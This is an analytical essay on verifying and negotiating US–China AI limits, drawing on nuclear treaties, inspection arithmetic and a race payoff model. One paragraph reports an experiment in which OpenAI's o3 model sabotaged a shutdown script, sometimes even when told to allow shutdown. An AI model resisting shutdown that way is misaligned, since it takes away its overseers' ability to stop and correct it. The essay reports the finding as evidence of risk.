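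American officials did not agree on how many tremors would look suspicious. CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* gives perhaps 100 requests for inspection a year. In February 1963 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events and thought intelligence might explain as many as half. Official policy was still ten inspections, but Foster considered six acceptable, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). At a White House meeting later that month, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the number of suspicious events at about 60. The meeting notes, in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), show that he thought six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test.

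Suppose that intelligence had narrowed the list to 30 suspicious events a year, and that six of them were secret tests. (American weapon designers thought they needed six or eight tests to turn one new device into a crude weapon.) If inspectors chose sites at random, they would have these chances of visiting at least one real test:

| Inspections a year | Six secret tests among 30 events | One secret test among 30 events |
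|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10% |
| 7 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 93% | 33% |

Real inspectors would do better than this if they chose the most suspicious tremors, and worse if they could not find the exact spot. Scientists could improve such estimates, but they could not decide whether a 50% chance of exposure would deter Moscow, or whether an 83% chance was worth four more visits by foreign officials.

Moscow did not base its number on seismology either. Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He also told Kennedy that inspections were unnecessary in general and that he was offering a few only to reach an agreement. He believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already accepted two to four in a conversation held without an interpreter, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. In April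 1963 the American and British ambassadors reportedly suggested a total of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). In July Khrushchev refused to allow any. The treaty signed that August left out underground tests, which then became "a routine event", in the words of the National Security Archive.

Officials in Washington kept arguing after the technical gap had closed. ACDA's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (1968) recounts that by July 1965, better instruments meant that three inspections would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. Moscow had withdrawn its offer by then, but the American military still objected to the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that inspectors can investigate only tremors that someone has detected, so a few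 more inspections would not expose tests too small to detect, which they thought could shift the military balance. ACDA accepted that some small tests would go undetected but expected them to make little difference.

The Chiefs were right that extra inspections could not find undetected tests, so technical facts limited what anyone could reasonably demand. But the two sides disagreed mainly about how much an undetected test would matter. Daley takes from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher the general lesson that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement about how much risk to accept. Opponents of a test ban could always point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which was physically possible but hard to do and might leave other traces.

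Negotiators of an AI agreement would likewise have to decide how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, how soon and with what probability. Someone who wanted no agreement could describe one more way of hiding a run and demand that inspectors be able to detect it.

### How better analysis can make agreement harder

Daley's main claim is that in AI these familiar difficulties feed one another. Suppose that the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and that a joint technical body checks records from the chips. The loop would run like this:

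1. Each government fears what the other could infer from the records, so it restricts what it hands over.
2. With fewer records, each government is less sure that the other is complying.
3. Each uses AI to get more out of the records it has. This improves its chances of detecting a forbidden run, but the same analysis can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially when combined with satellite images, hiring data and publications.
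4. Each government now has to assume the worst about any record it provides, including what better AI might extract from it in five years' time. It restricts access further, while asking the other side for more.
5. Opponents of the agreement in each capital cite the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive inspections, which bring back the fear in the first step.

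Progress in AI speeds up the loop. More efficient training also makes the agreed limit a worse guide to what a model can do, which gives opponents another argument.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that states accept monitoring more readily when they have "demonstrable control", meaning that the inspected state can see exactly what the other side is collecting. A fixed camera offers a good deal of control, because both sides can agree on its resolution and line of sight. A human inspector offers less, because nobody can check what a person remembers. AI analysis offers very little, because the inspected state does not know what its rival's software can infer, and the rival cannot explain without revealing its own secrets. Of the four monitoring technologies she examines, Vaynman expects only AI to make agreements less likely overall. She expects small satellites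 to make them more likely, because they collect information without anyone's permission.

The loop is a plausible prediction and each link has some precedent, but no government has yet tested it with an AI agreement. It is uncertain whether better analysis would expose secrets faster than it removed doubt, and neither Daley nor Vaynman measures this. The 1987 missile treaty is evidence that the loop can also run in reverse, since the two governments reduced the access they demanded and accepted that some violations might go unnoticed.

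### Separating the signal from the secret

To address this, Daley proposes a design requirement he calls "filterability". Inspectors should receive an answer about compliance without other information about the site, and the inspected side should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at the missile plant did roughly this. An AI version might be a chip that reports only whether a training run crossed the limit, whereas an hourly log of chip use would reveal a company's working pattern.

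Before any such system was used, the technical body would have to state what each channel could reveal, test what an adversary could learn from repeated queries or by combining the answers with other data, and limit how long it kept records. Daley also wants the two sides to test claims about evasion jointly, under conditions agreed beforehand, so that opponents cannot start a new technical controversy whenever an agreement is close. He expects these measures to slow the loop rather than stop it, and admits that the filter's effectiveness against a hostile government is conjecture. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leakage in only six narrow verification tasks, far short of what a treaty would require.

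Keeping secrets out of the evidence also conflicts with the best answer to unreliable monitoring, which is to collect several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate layers so that a cheater has to defeat them all, but each added layer gives the other side more data to combine to infer secrets. A single yes-or-no report reveals little, but inspectors with nothing to compare it with will find it hard to spot a false one. Negotiators would again have to make a political judgement about how much risk of exposed secrets and undetected cheating to accept.

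### If the secrets have already leaked

One reply to Daley is that AI companies' secrets already reach rival states, so inspectors would reveal little new. The principle is sound. Vaynman similarly points out that admitting inspectors to a military base does not reveal its location if commercial satellites have already photographed it. Some knowledge about AI does spread openly, through published training methods and distillation.

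Outsiders cannot say how much else has leaked, however, because successful spying stays secret. Stolen information may also be old, partial or planted, while an inspector's records would be current and authentic. The argument that much has already leaked is most convincing for commercial know-how, but it has little force for military and intelligence work on the same chips, because governments protect that work more carefully.

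The two sides are also unlikely to leak equally. Coe and Vaynman report that during the Cold War, Washington favoured inspections because it believed its open society already gave away more than the Soviet Union's closed one. Moscow resisted them. If American AI companies leak more than Chinese ones, inspections would reveal more new information about China than about the United States, giving Beijing more reason to refuse.

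### Warning instead of a ceiling

The other reply is that governments could settle for a less demanding agreement. In Daley's example, each side may train whatever AI models it likes, provided it tells the other first. He calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, but says it could still spare both sides an expensive rush to catch up after a surprise.

Coe and Vaynman's model supports the idea. They observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon matters less. Similarly, a state that fails to declare a permitted run gains only some secrecy about it. If this gain, G, is small, a lower chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

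But inspectors would still need the same kinds of evidence. To confirm that nobody has made a large undeclared run, they would have to tell training from other work, just as under a cap. They would also have to detect the run before the developer finishes it and copies the model, because detection after that provides, as Daley puts it, "information, not a warning".

A high threshold would reduce the access inspectors need far more than replacing a cap with a warning would. At a data centre with 10,000 chips, monthly inspections would be enough for a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> would require almost continuous monitoring. Inspectors could also ignore most small sites under the higher threshold, since a cluster of 1,000 chips would take about eight years to reach it.

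The case for a warning arrangement also depends on G staying small. If a government believes a short lead in AI could become permanent, it will place a high value on keeping a single run secret. Daley accepts that the leading country would then have no reason to join.

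## Why rival powers accept limits, and whether the United States and China would

A government has to want a limit before it will accept inspectors. Washington and Moscow could not agree on any limit in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. By 1972 they had agreed on several, although they hardly trusted each other more.

### What the Baruch Plan asked of Moscow

The plan grew out of a March 1946 report by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority. They concluded that inspectors alone could not stop a government from turning civil nuclear work into weapons. They therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors, and spread the plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would alert the others, which would still have plants on theirs.

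Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added terms that Moscow liked even less. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would keep its bombs until the authority was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb programme first. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed eliminating the bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. Neither government would make itself vulnerable before the other had met its obligations.

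Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the episode, which Hatz reviews, describes the years after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential Americans considered giving up their nuclear monopoly. Support then declined as Cold War tensions grew, governments worried about sovereignty, secrecy became excessive and politicians in Washington manoeuvred against one another. Moscow's refusal was therefore not the only reason the plan failed.

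A fairer plan might have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. A country that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept second place permanently. Beijing could reason the same way about a freeze on AI at today's level.

### What had changed by 1972

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and both had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack. Neither could expect to win a nuclear war or to build a lead that would let it win one. In 1972 they froze the number of missile launchers. They also limited missile defences, so each side in effect agreed to stay vulnerable. An effective defence on one side would have pushed the other to build more missiles to get past it.

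According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the NPT, which they say became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what "AI stability" would mean and what they would gain from mutual restraint.

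Parity was not always necessary, though. The United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the partial test ban in 1963. The ban required little sacrifice from either, because both could keep testing underground and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests without inspectors. It hindered newcomers such as France and China more, and they refused to sign. A shared wish to hold back others can therefore produce agreement between unequal powers if the limit requires little sacrifice from either.

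This shared wish is weaker in AI. Terrorists with a capable model would threaten both countries, as analysts point out in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But the models terrorists can download are usually ones that companies chose to publish, and Chinese companies publish many of the best. To keep such models from spreading, Beijing would have to restrain its own industry, whereas the NPT mostly restrained third countries.

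The 1972 agreements limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. Rivals tend to limit what they can count and compete on what is left unrestricted. If they limited training compute, they would probably compete to develop better algorithms.

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

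The treaty could not last long once the governments had stopped cooperating on almost everything else, even though inspectors could still count warheads. China was also enlarging its arsenal quickly, which made a limit on only two countries less attractive to Washington, and Beijing refused to join talks while its arsenal was still much smaller than the other two. An AI agreement between the two present leaders could face the same problem if a third country caught up.

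The lapse of a limit would matter sooner for AI than for nuclear weapons. Russia or the United States would need months or years to load stored warheads onto its whole force of existing missiles, and longer to build new ones. A compute limit leaves the chips in their data centres. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations 29 days after the limit ended. Negotiators who expect an agreement to end some day would therefore have reason to limit stocks of chips as well.

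### A model of the race

Simple arithmetic shows why parity matters so much. Suppose two countries are racing to build the most capable AI. Winning is worth 100 to either country and losing −100. Racing carries a chance *r* of a disaster worth −1,000 to each country, whoever is ahead. If both hold back, each gets 0. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

A country that has a chance *p* of winning can expect this from racing:

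100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*r*

With even odds, the first two terms cancel and leave −1,000*r*, so any risk of disaster makes mutual restraint the better choice for both. A side with a 70% chance of winning expects 70 − 30 = 40, less 1,000*r*, so it should prefer restraint only if *r* is above 4%.

| Chance of winning | Expected value of racing, before the risk of disaster | Restraint is better if *r* exceeds |
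|---|---|---|
| 30% | −40 | Better even with no risk |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 20 | 2% |
| 70% | 40 | 4% |
| 90% | 80 | 8% |

A country that is behind in AI has reason to want restraint even if the technology is safe. So if China is behind, its calls for international rules give Americans little evidence of how dangerous Beijing thinks AI is, or of whether it would follow the rules.

In the model, the leader might also accept restraint at a lower level of risk in exchange for better terms. Suppose that restraint leaves the leader with an advantage worth *x* and its rival with an equal loss. At a risk of 1%, the leader expects 30 from racing and the rival expects −50, so any *x* between 30 and 50 is better for both than a race. An equal bargain, with *x* at 0, would fail at that level of risk.

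The Soviet Union rejected an unequal bargain in 1946, probably because it rated its own chances much higher than 30%. It also had no assurance that the United States would hand over its bombs at the end. An agreement that preserves one side's lead can be rational in theory, but the weaker side has to believe that it is behind and that the stronger side won't use its advantage to take more.

### What the model leaves out

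The most serious omission is cheating. Suppose two evenly matched countries have agreed to hold back, but one races in secret and is sure to win unless its rival notices. Its expected payoff is 100 − 1,000*r*, which is better than keeping the agreement whenever *r* is below 10%.

Inspections reduce the expected gain from cheating. If the rival detects the secret project in time with probability *d*, and both then race on even terms, the cheater's expected payoff is 100(1 − *d*) − 1,000*r*, where *r* is the risk of disaster. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *d* reaches 1 − 10*r*. Inspectors therefore need a 90% chance of detection if the risk of disaster is 1%, but only 60% if it is 4%. Governments that fear the technology more can accept weaker inspections, which helps if, as Coe and Vaynman argue, they will tolerate only limited access.

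Countries can also misjudge their odds of winning. If each gives itself a 70% chance, they cannot both be right, but both will keep racing unless they put *r* above 4%. The available indicators of the American lead differ widely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes China's chip makers are probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need six months to catch up, which suggests a much shorter lead.

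The two governments may also disagree about *r*. The leader's estimate matters more, because in the model the follower would agree to limits anyway. Estimates vary enormously. ABC News cites a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10%, and analysts who disagree about how likely any such catastrophe is. *r* should include only the risk that racing adds, so the 10% figure is not quite the same measure. But human extinction would surely be more than ten times as bad as losing a race. If the loss from disaster is set at 10,000 rather than 1,000, the 70% leader's threshold falls to 0.4%.

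The value of *r* isn't really fixed either. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the logic of arms races and patent races. In this model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can even raise the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. If the model is right, parity makes a race more dangerous, even though it also makes restraint easier to accept.

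### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any AI treaty with China. Michaela Dodge studies nuclear policy at the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. They argue that political conflict causes arms races and that American and Chinese aims for the world are incompatible, so a treaty would address the arms race but not the conflict behind it.

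They give two reasons why Beijing nevertheless favours limits. The first is that it intends to cheat. American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would prevent enforcement in China. The second is that China is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone slows down, and gains more if it secretly speeds up while others slow down.

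Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible. The same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design within a day, and an inspector would find no change in it. They want Washington to deny China and its allies chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise, while American developers go as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could extend it to ten.

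The point about slowing the leader is sound, and the model gives the same result. But that point applies to any country that is behind, including one that would honour the agreement, so it is not evidence of a plan to cheat. The point about cheating is also right if nobody inspects, so the case the two make depends on whether inspections are as hopeless as they believe.

Their example about the many uses of one model is a good argument against policing use, but a much weaker one against limiting large training runs, which need big sites and a great many chips. In a section they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, they assert that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, but they offer little argument for this. Their own policy requires Washington to control, among other things, chips that have already left the factory. An authority that could track chips well enough to keep them from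 China would have built a good part of the registry that a treaty needs. Denying China chips does require less than a treaty, since it doesn't need China's consent and still does some good when some chips get through, as they admit happens now.

The history they cite is mixed. The Treaty of Versailles limited only a defeated Germany, so it is weak evidence about mutual limits. Moscow did break agreements, most flagrantly by running a huge biological weapons programme under a treaty that had no inspectors. But for most of the time New START was in force, Washington judged that Russia was within the ceilings of that treaty, which provided for inspections. That fits the view that inspections matter at least as much as the character of the government.

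Dodge and Hochberg recommend maximum speed without estimating *r*, how likely a disaster would be. Yet they describe an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg take this seriously enough to call for treating AI models as possible agents in their own right. A leader with good odds should race if the risk is small, but it has to know that first.

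Their half-life estimate is also a reason to negotiate now. If American leverage will fade within a decade even with good policy, Washington can get better terms today than it will later.

### Replies from both countries

Many American and Chinese writers start instead from the danger the two countries share. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, among them the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Stewart thought that naming the same dangers was part of what states had to do before acting collectively. The agreement is evidence that experts on both sides can do this, but it does not bind their governments.

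Chinese commentary close to the government has moved on to practical details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in October 2026 by 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, sets out an agenda for talks with Washington. It proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. Such rules would offer some protection against the cheating that Dodge and Hochberg predict, but they cover only accidents and would not stop anyone from racing.

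In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could enforce this kind of safety regulation at home, and would give up less of any lead it has than under a cap on capability.

In the United States, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, describes a difficulty much like the one in the model. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI vital to global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before they need to. Their approach does not require parity between the two countries or a shared estimate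 of the risk.

Two AI company leaders have adopted limited restraint without waiting for China. In September 2026, Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI, according to ABC News. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Such slowdowns may last only while the American companies are ahead.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

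"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" relies on fear of sabotage, rather than an agreement, to restrain rival powers. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a government that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would fear permanent domination and act to stop it. It could start by spying, move on to cyberattacks that quietly ruin a training run, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The proposal is one of three parts of a wider strategy, along with making the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors.

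In the race model's terms, a credible threat of sabotage lowers the leader's chance of winning. This brings the odds closer to even and to the point where restraint suits both sides. Mutual vulnerability had the same effect with nuclear weapons, and with AI the weaker power would create that vulnerability by threatening the leader's data centres.

However, governments face an easier decision under nuclear deterrence. They have to retaliate only after an attack, which they can hardly fail to notice. Under the AI version, a government would have to strike first, based on an estimate of how close its rival was, and Rehman doubts that anyone could make that estimate. It would also have to act quickly, since a 29-day training run leaves less than a month to detect it, understand it and attack. Destroying the data centre achieves little once the developer has copied the weights elsewhere.

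The target could also retaliate. Iran had no nuclear weapons when it was struck in 2025, but China and the United States both have them. Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. If such threats work, threats of sabotage would be much less effective. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to set out the steps of escalation in advance and build data centres far from cities, though an attack could still harm civilians who rely on the data centres' services.

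Covert sabotage is more plausible than bombing because the attacker can deny it and the victim may mistake it for a technical fault. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and a government that demonstrates it can get into a rival's data centre gives the rival a chance to repair the weakness. Fear of sabotage would probably make leaders both more cautious and more secretive. That secrecy would make it harder for either side to tell when the other was close.

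### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the meeting produced little. They held another AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry called it the first under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to make it a standing dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents.

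Each government published its own text, and the two are nearly identical. In the American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it an "AI Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange "in November 2026". Both texts add a bilateral communication channel for incidents without defining an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the channel to be used, or what each side would tell the other. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general,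 so the American title does not mean that the talks concern systems beyond human ability.

On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI. It is not clear from the public record whether officials also held the promised November round. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention one, and a Caixin caption published on 24 November still listed the next dialogue as due that month. The leaders' conversation may have replaced the officials' round.

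The accounts of that conversation differ in emphasis:

- Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so this would be a much wider commitment.
- Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua, whose report has nothing about military operations.
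- Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back.

None of this limits what either country may train, and neither government has described a way to check the promise about military operations. The United States had tightened its chip controls again three days before the meeting. For now, Washington is combining talks about accidents with the denial of inputs that Dodge and Hochberg recommend. The model predicts roughly this behavior from a leader that thinks its odds are good and the risk is low. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

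Some people have compared the incident channel to the hotline of 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took many hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up a direct teleprinter link. Its annex covered the cable route, backup radio circuit, equipment and encryption, and the link was running by the end of August. The sentence on AI incidents includes none of these details, although officials may since have worked out some of them in private.

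The hotline also had an obvious purpose, since both leaders knew what a nuclear crisis was. A closer precedent for an AI channel is a 1971 agreement in which each superpower promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could lead to war. The two governments agreed on this rule about when to make contact eight years after they set up the hotline. A channel helps only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

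## The bargain with other states, and what happens to violators

An agreement between the United States and China would leave about 190 other countries free to build or host whatever the two had given up. The NPT's drafters faced the same problem and settled it with a trade between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them.

| Article | What the NPT requires | A possible AI counterpart |
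|---|---|---|
| I | The five weapon states give nuclear weapons to nobody and help no other state to make them | Leading countries stop dangerous model weights from leaving by sale or publication |
| II | All other members never build or acquire nuclear weapons | Other members train nothing above an agreed limit |
| III | Those members accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and exporters sell to them only under safeguards | Inspectors visit data centres, and chip sellers make this a condition of sale |
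| IV | Every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and members able to share it do so | Members get chips, access to models, or both |
| VI | All members negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming | The leaders accept limits on their own models |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests | The same, although three months is enough for three 29-day training runs |

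### Haves and have-nots

The treaty defines a weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested in 1974 and could have joined only by disarming, so it never joined. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

Non-nuclear countries inside the treaty complain too. Inspectors check their compliance with Articles II and III, but nobody inspects the five recognized nuclear powers' compliance with Article VI, the disarmament clause, which has no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow cut theirs, but that trend is now less reassuring. Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that President Macron announced plans in March 2026 to enlarge France's arsenal.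 In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and any member can block the final document. The May 2026 conference ended without a final document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Perry World House reports that the conference chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus. The conference also failed to address the use of AI with nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

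A failed NPT review conference leaves states' obligations unchanged, and IAEA inspections do not depend on its outcome. The treaty can survive a run of such failures because its central promise, not to build a bomb, needs no updating. A limit on training compute needs updating every year or two as methods improve, so an AI treaty that required all its members to agree on each update would probably be obsolete before its second review conference.

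Most states without nuclear weapons stay in the NPT despite the complaint, partly because the treaty also binds their neighbours. A country that gives up the bomb gains a good deal if its regional rival does the same. This benefit would be smaller with AI. Kenya has little reason to fear a frontier model trained in Tanzania, and both have more to fear from models made in California or Hangzhou. For most countries, the important part of an AI treaty would therefore be its equivalent of Article VI, which has the worst record of any part of the nuclear bargain.

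### Atoms for Peace

The promise of technology in Article IV is older than the treaty. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments pool nuclear material under an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. The United States then sold research reactors to dozens of countries and trained their engineers. Buyers had to promise peaceful use, and many later accepted inspections in return for supplies. The programme therefore got governments used to accepting conditions years before the NPT made safeguards a general requirement.

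It also helped India build a bomb. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor near Bombay, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. Both obtained a promise of peaceful use but no inspections. The United States had meanwhile declassified the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Indian engineers, some trained in the United States, built a plant that extracted the plutonium for the 1974 test, which India called a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

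Dodge and Hochberg treat this as the normal result of such programmes. They also cite Pakistan and Iran. Iran signed a cooperation agreement with Washington in 1957 and received a research reactor a decade later. They argue that a scheme for sharing dual-use technology does not restrain a country determined to have weapons and may help it build them.

The Indian case is better evidence against sharing without inspection than against sharing itself, because Canada signed the contract before the IAEA existed. Baker found no such diversion under full safeguards, and Iran's centrifuges came from Khan's network rather than from its American reactor. But inspectors can do nothing about training. An engineer who has learned to handle plutonium keeps that skill after the agreement ends.

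So what the donor gives away matters a great deal. If access to a model is like purchased reactor fuel, then a large cluster of chips, or a team trained to run one, is closer to an extraction plant, because the recipient can use it to make its own models.

### Chips for Peace, NPT+ and China's organisation

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" comes closest to copying the full exchange, with shared benefits for members and denial of chips to everyone else. One useful difference from the NPT is that the countries making the most powerful systems would have to regulate themselves from the start, whereas the nuclear-weapon states only promised to negotiate disarmament.

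Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, propose "NPT+", under which the countries with the most capable AI would keep it from spreading and also accept common norms on how they use it. If that proved too weak, Emery-Xu and colleagues would be willing to revive the Baruch Plan's idea of international control of the technology itself. They concede that a club of advanced states may deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, a charge critics have long made against the nuclear system.

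China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has got further than either. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members a few weeks later. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are among them, and Iran joined after the ceremony. The United States, India, Japan and every EU country are absent. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature did so on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily. Three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, according to the business outlet Yicai.

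Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the organisation's articles. It deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks are to match countries that need AI with suppliers, help members build expertise, align technical standards and encourage an open-source ecosystem. Any state may apply, with no conditions on its conduct, and a member may leave after a year's notice. With only three members, two would make a quorum.

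Like Article IV of the NPT, the agreement provides members with technology, but it has no equivalent of Article II, which bars non-nuclear states from acquiring nuclear weapons, or Article III, which requires them to accept safeguards. As Magliveras describes it, the agreement has no limit on training, no inspectors and no penalty. It is therefore not a control measure, though its council could adopt stricter rules later. The lack of restrictions makes it easy to join, and it answers a real grievance about who governs AI. At the launch, Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

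Dodge and Hochberg see WAICO as a way for Beijing to write the rules while speeding the flow of technology to itself and its friends. They may be right, but for a nuclear-style bargain it matters more that WAICO is a competing offer. If Washington will sell chips only to countries that admit inspectors, and Beijing offers AI with no such condition, few countries will admit inspectors. A bargain with other states therefore depends on the two largest AI suppliers agreeing on conditions of sale, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do.

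### What members would get that outsiders would not

A promised benefit persuades a country to join an agreement only if the country can't easily get that benefit otherwise. Nuclear technology usually met this condition, because a country refused reactors and fuel would have needed decades and billions of dollars to make its own. Capable open-weight AI models, however, are free to download. Dodge and Hochberg recount that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia added DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, to their services within days to weeks. No government could have withheld R1 from a country that refused to join an agreement.

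Some invented numbers show how far this weakens the bargain. Suppose a year's use of the best model is worth 100 to a country, and a free model gives it 80. Without the best model, the country loses 20. If it would lose 30 by accepting inspections and limits, it won't join. But a free model still needs chips to run on. If the country could get only 10 from it without new chips, it would lose 90 by being shut out of both chips and the best model, and joining would clearly be worthwhile.

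Chips are therefore the better thing to offer, as the title "Chips for Peace" suggests. They also wear out, so suppliers keep their leverage, much as a fuel supplier does with a reactor. But an outsider could regain its 80 by renting computing from a company abroad that runs the free model for it, unless members policed rentals too. Stopping those rentals would hurt hospitals and schools in countries that were never going to train anything dangerous. Their governments might well join, but they would think the terms unfair.

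Other benefits depend on timing. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It gave selected defenders access to the model before anyone else. A treaty could give member governments such warnings first. A free model that finds the same flaws a year later wouldn't replace an early warning, because attackers may have used the flaws by then. The advantage would be brief, though, because software companies normally send fixes to all their customers. Withholding warnings from non-members could also endanger members, because attackers who break into a non-member's bank or hospital can use it to reach a member's.

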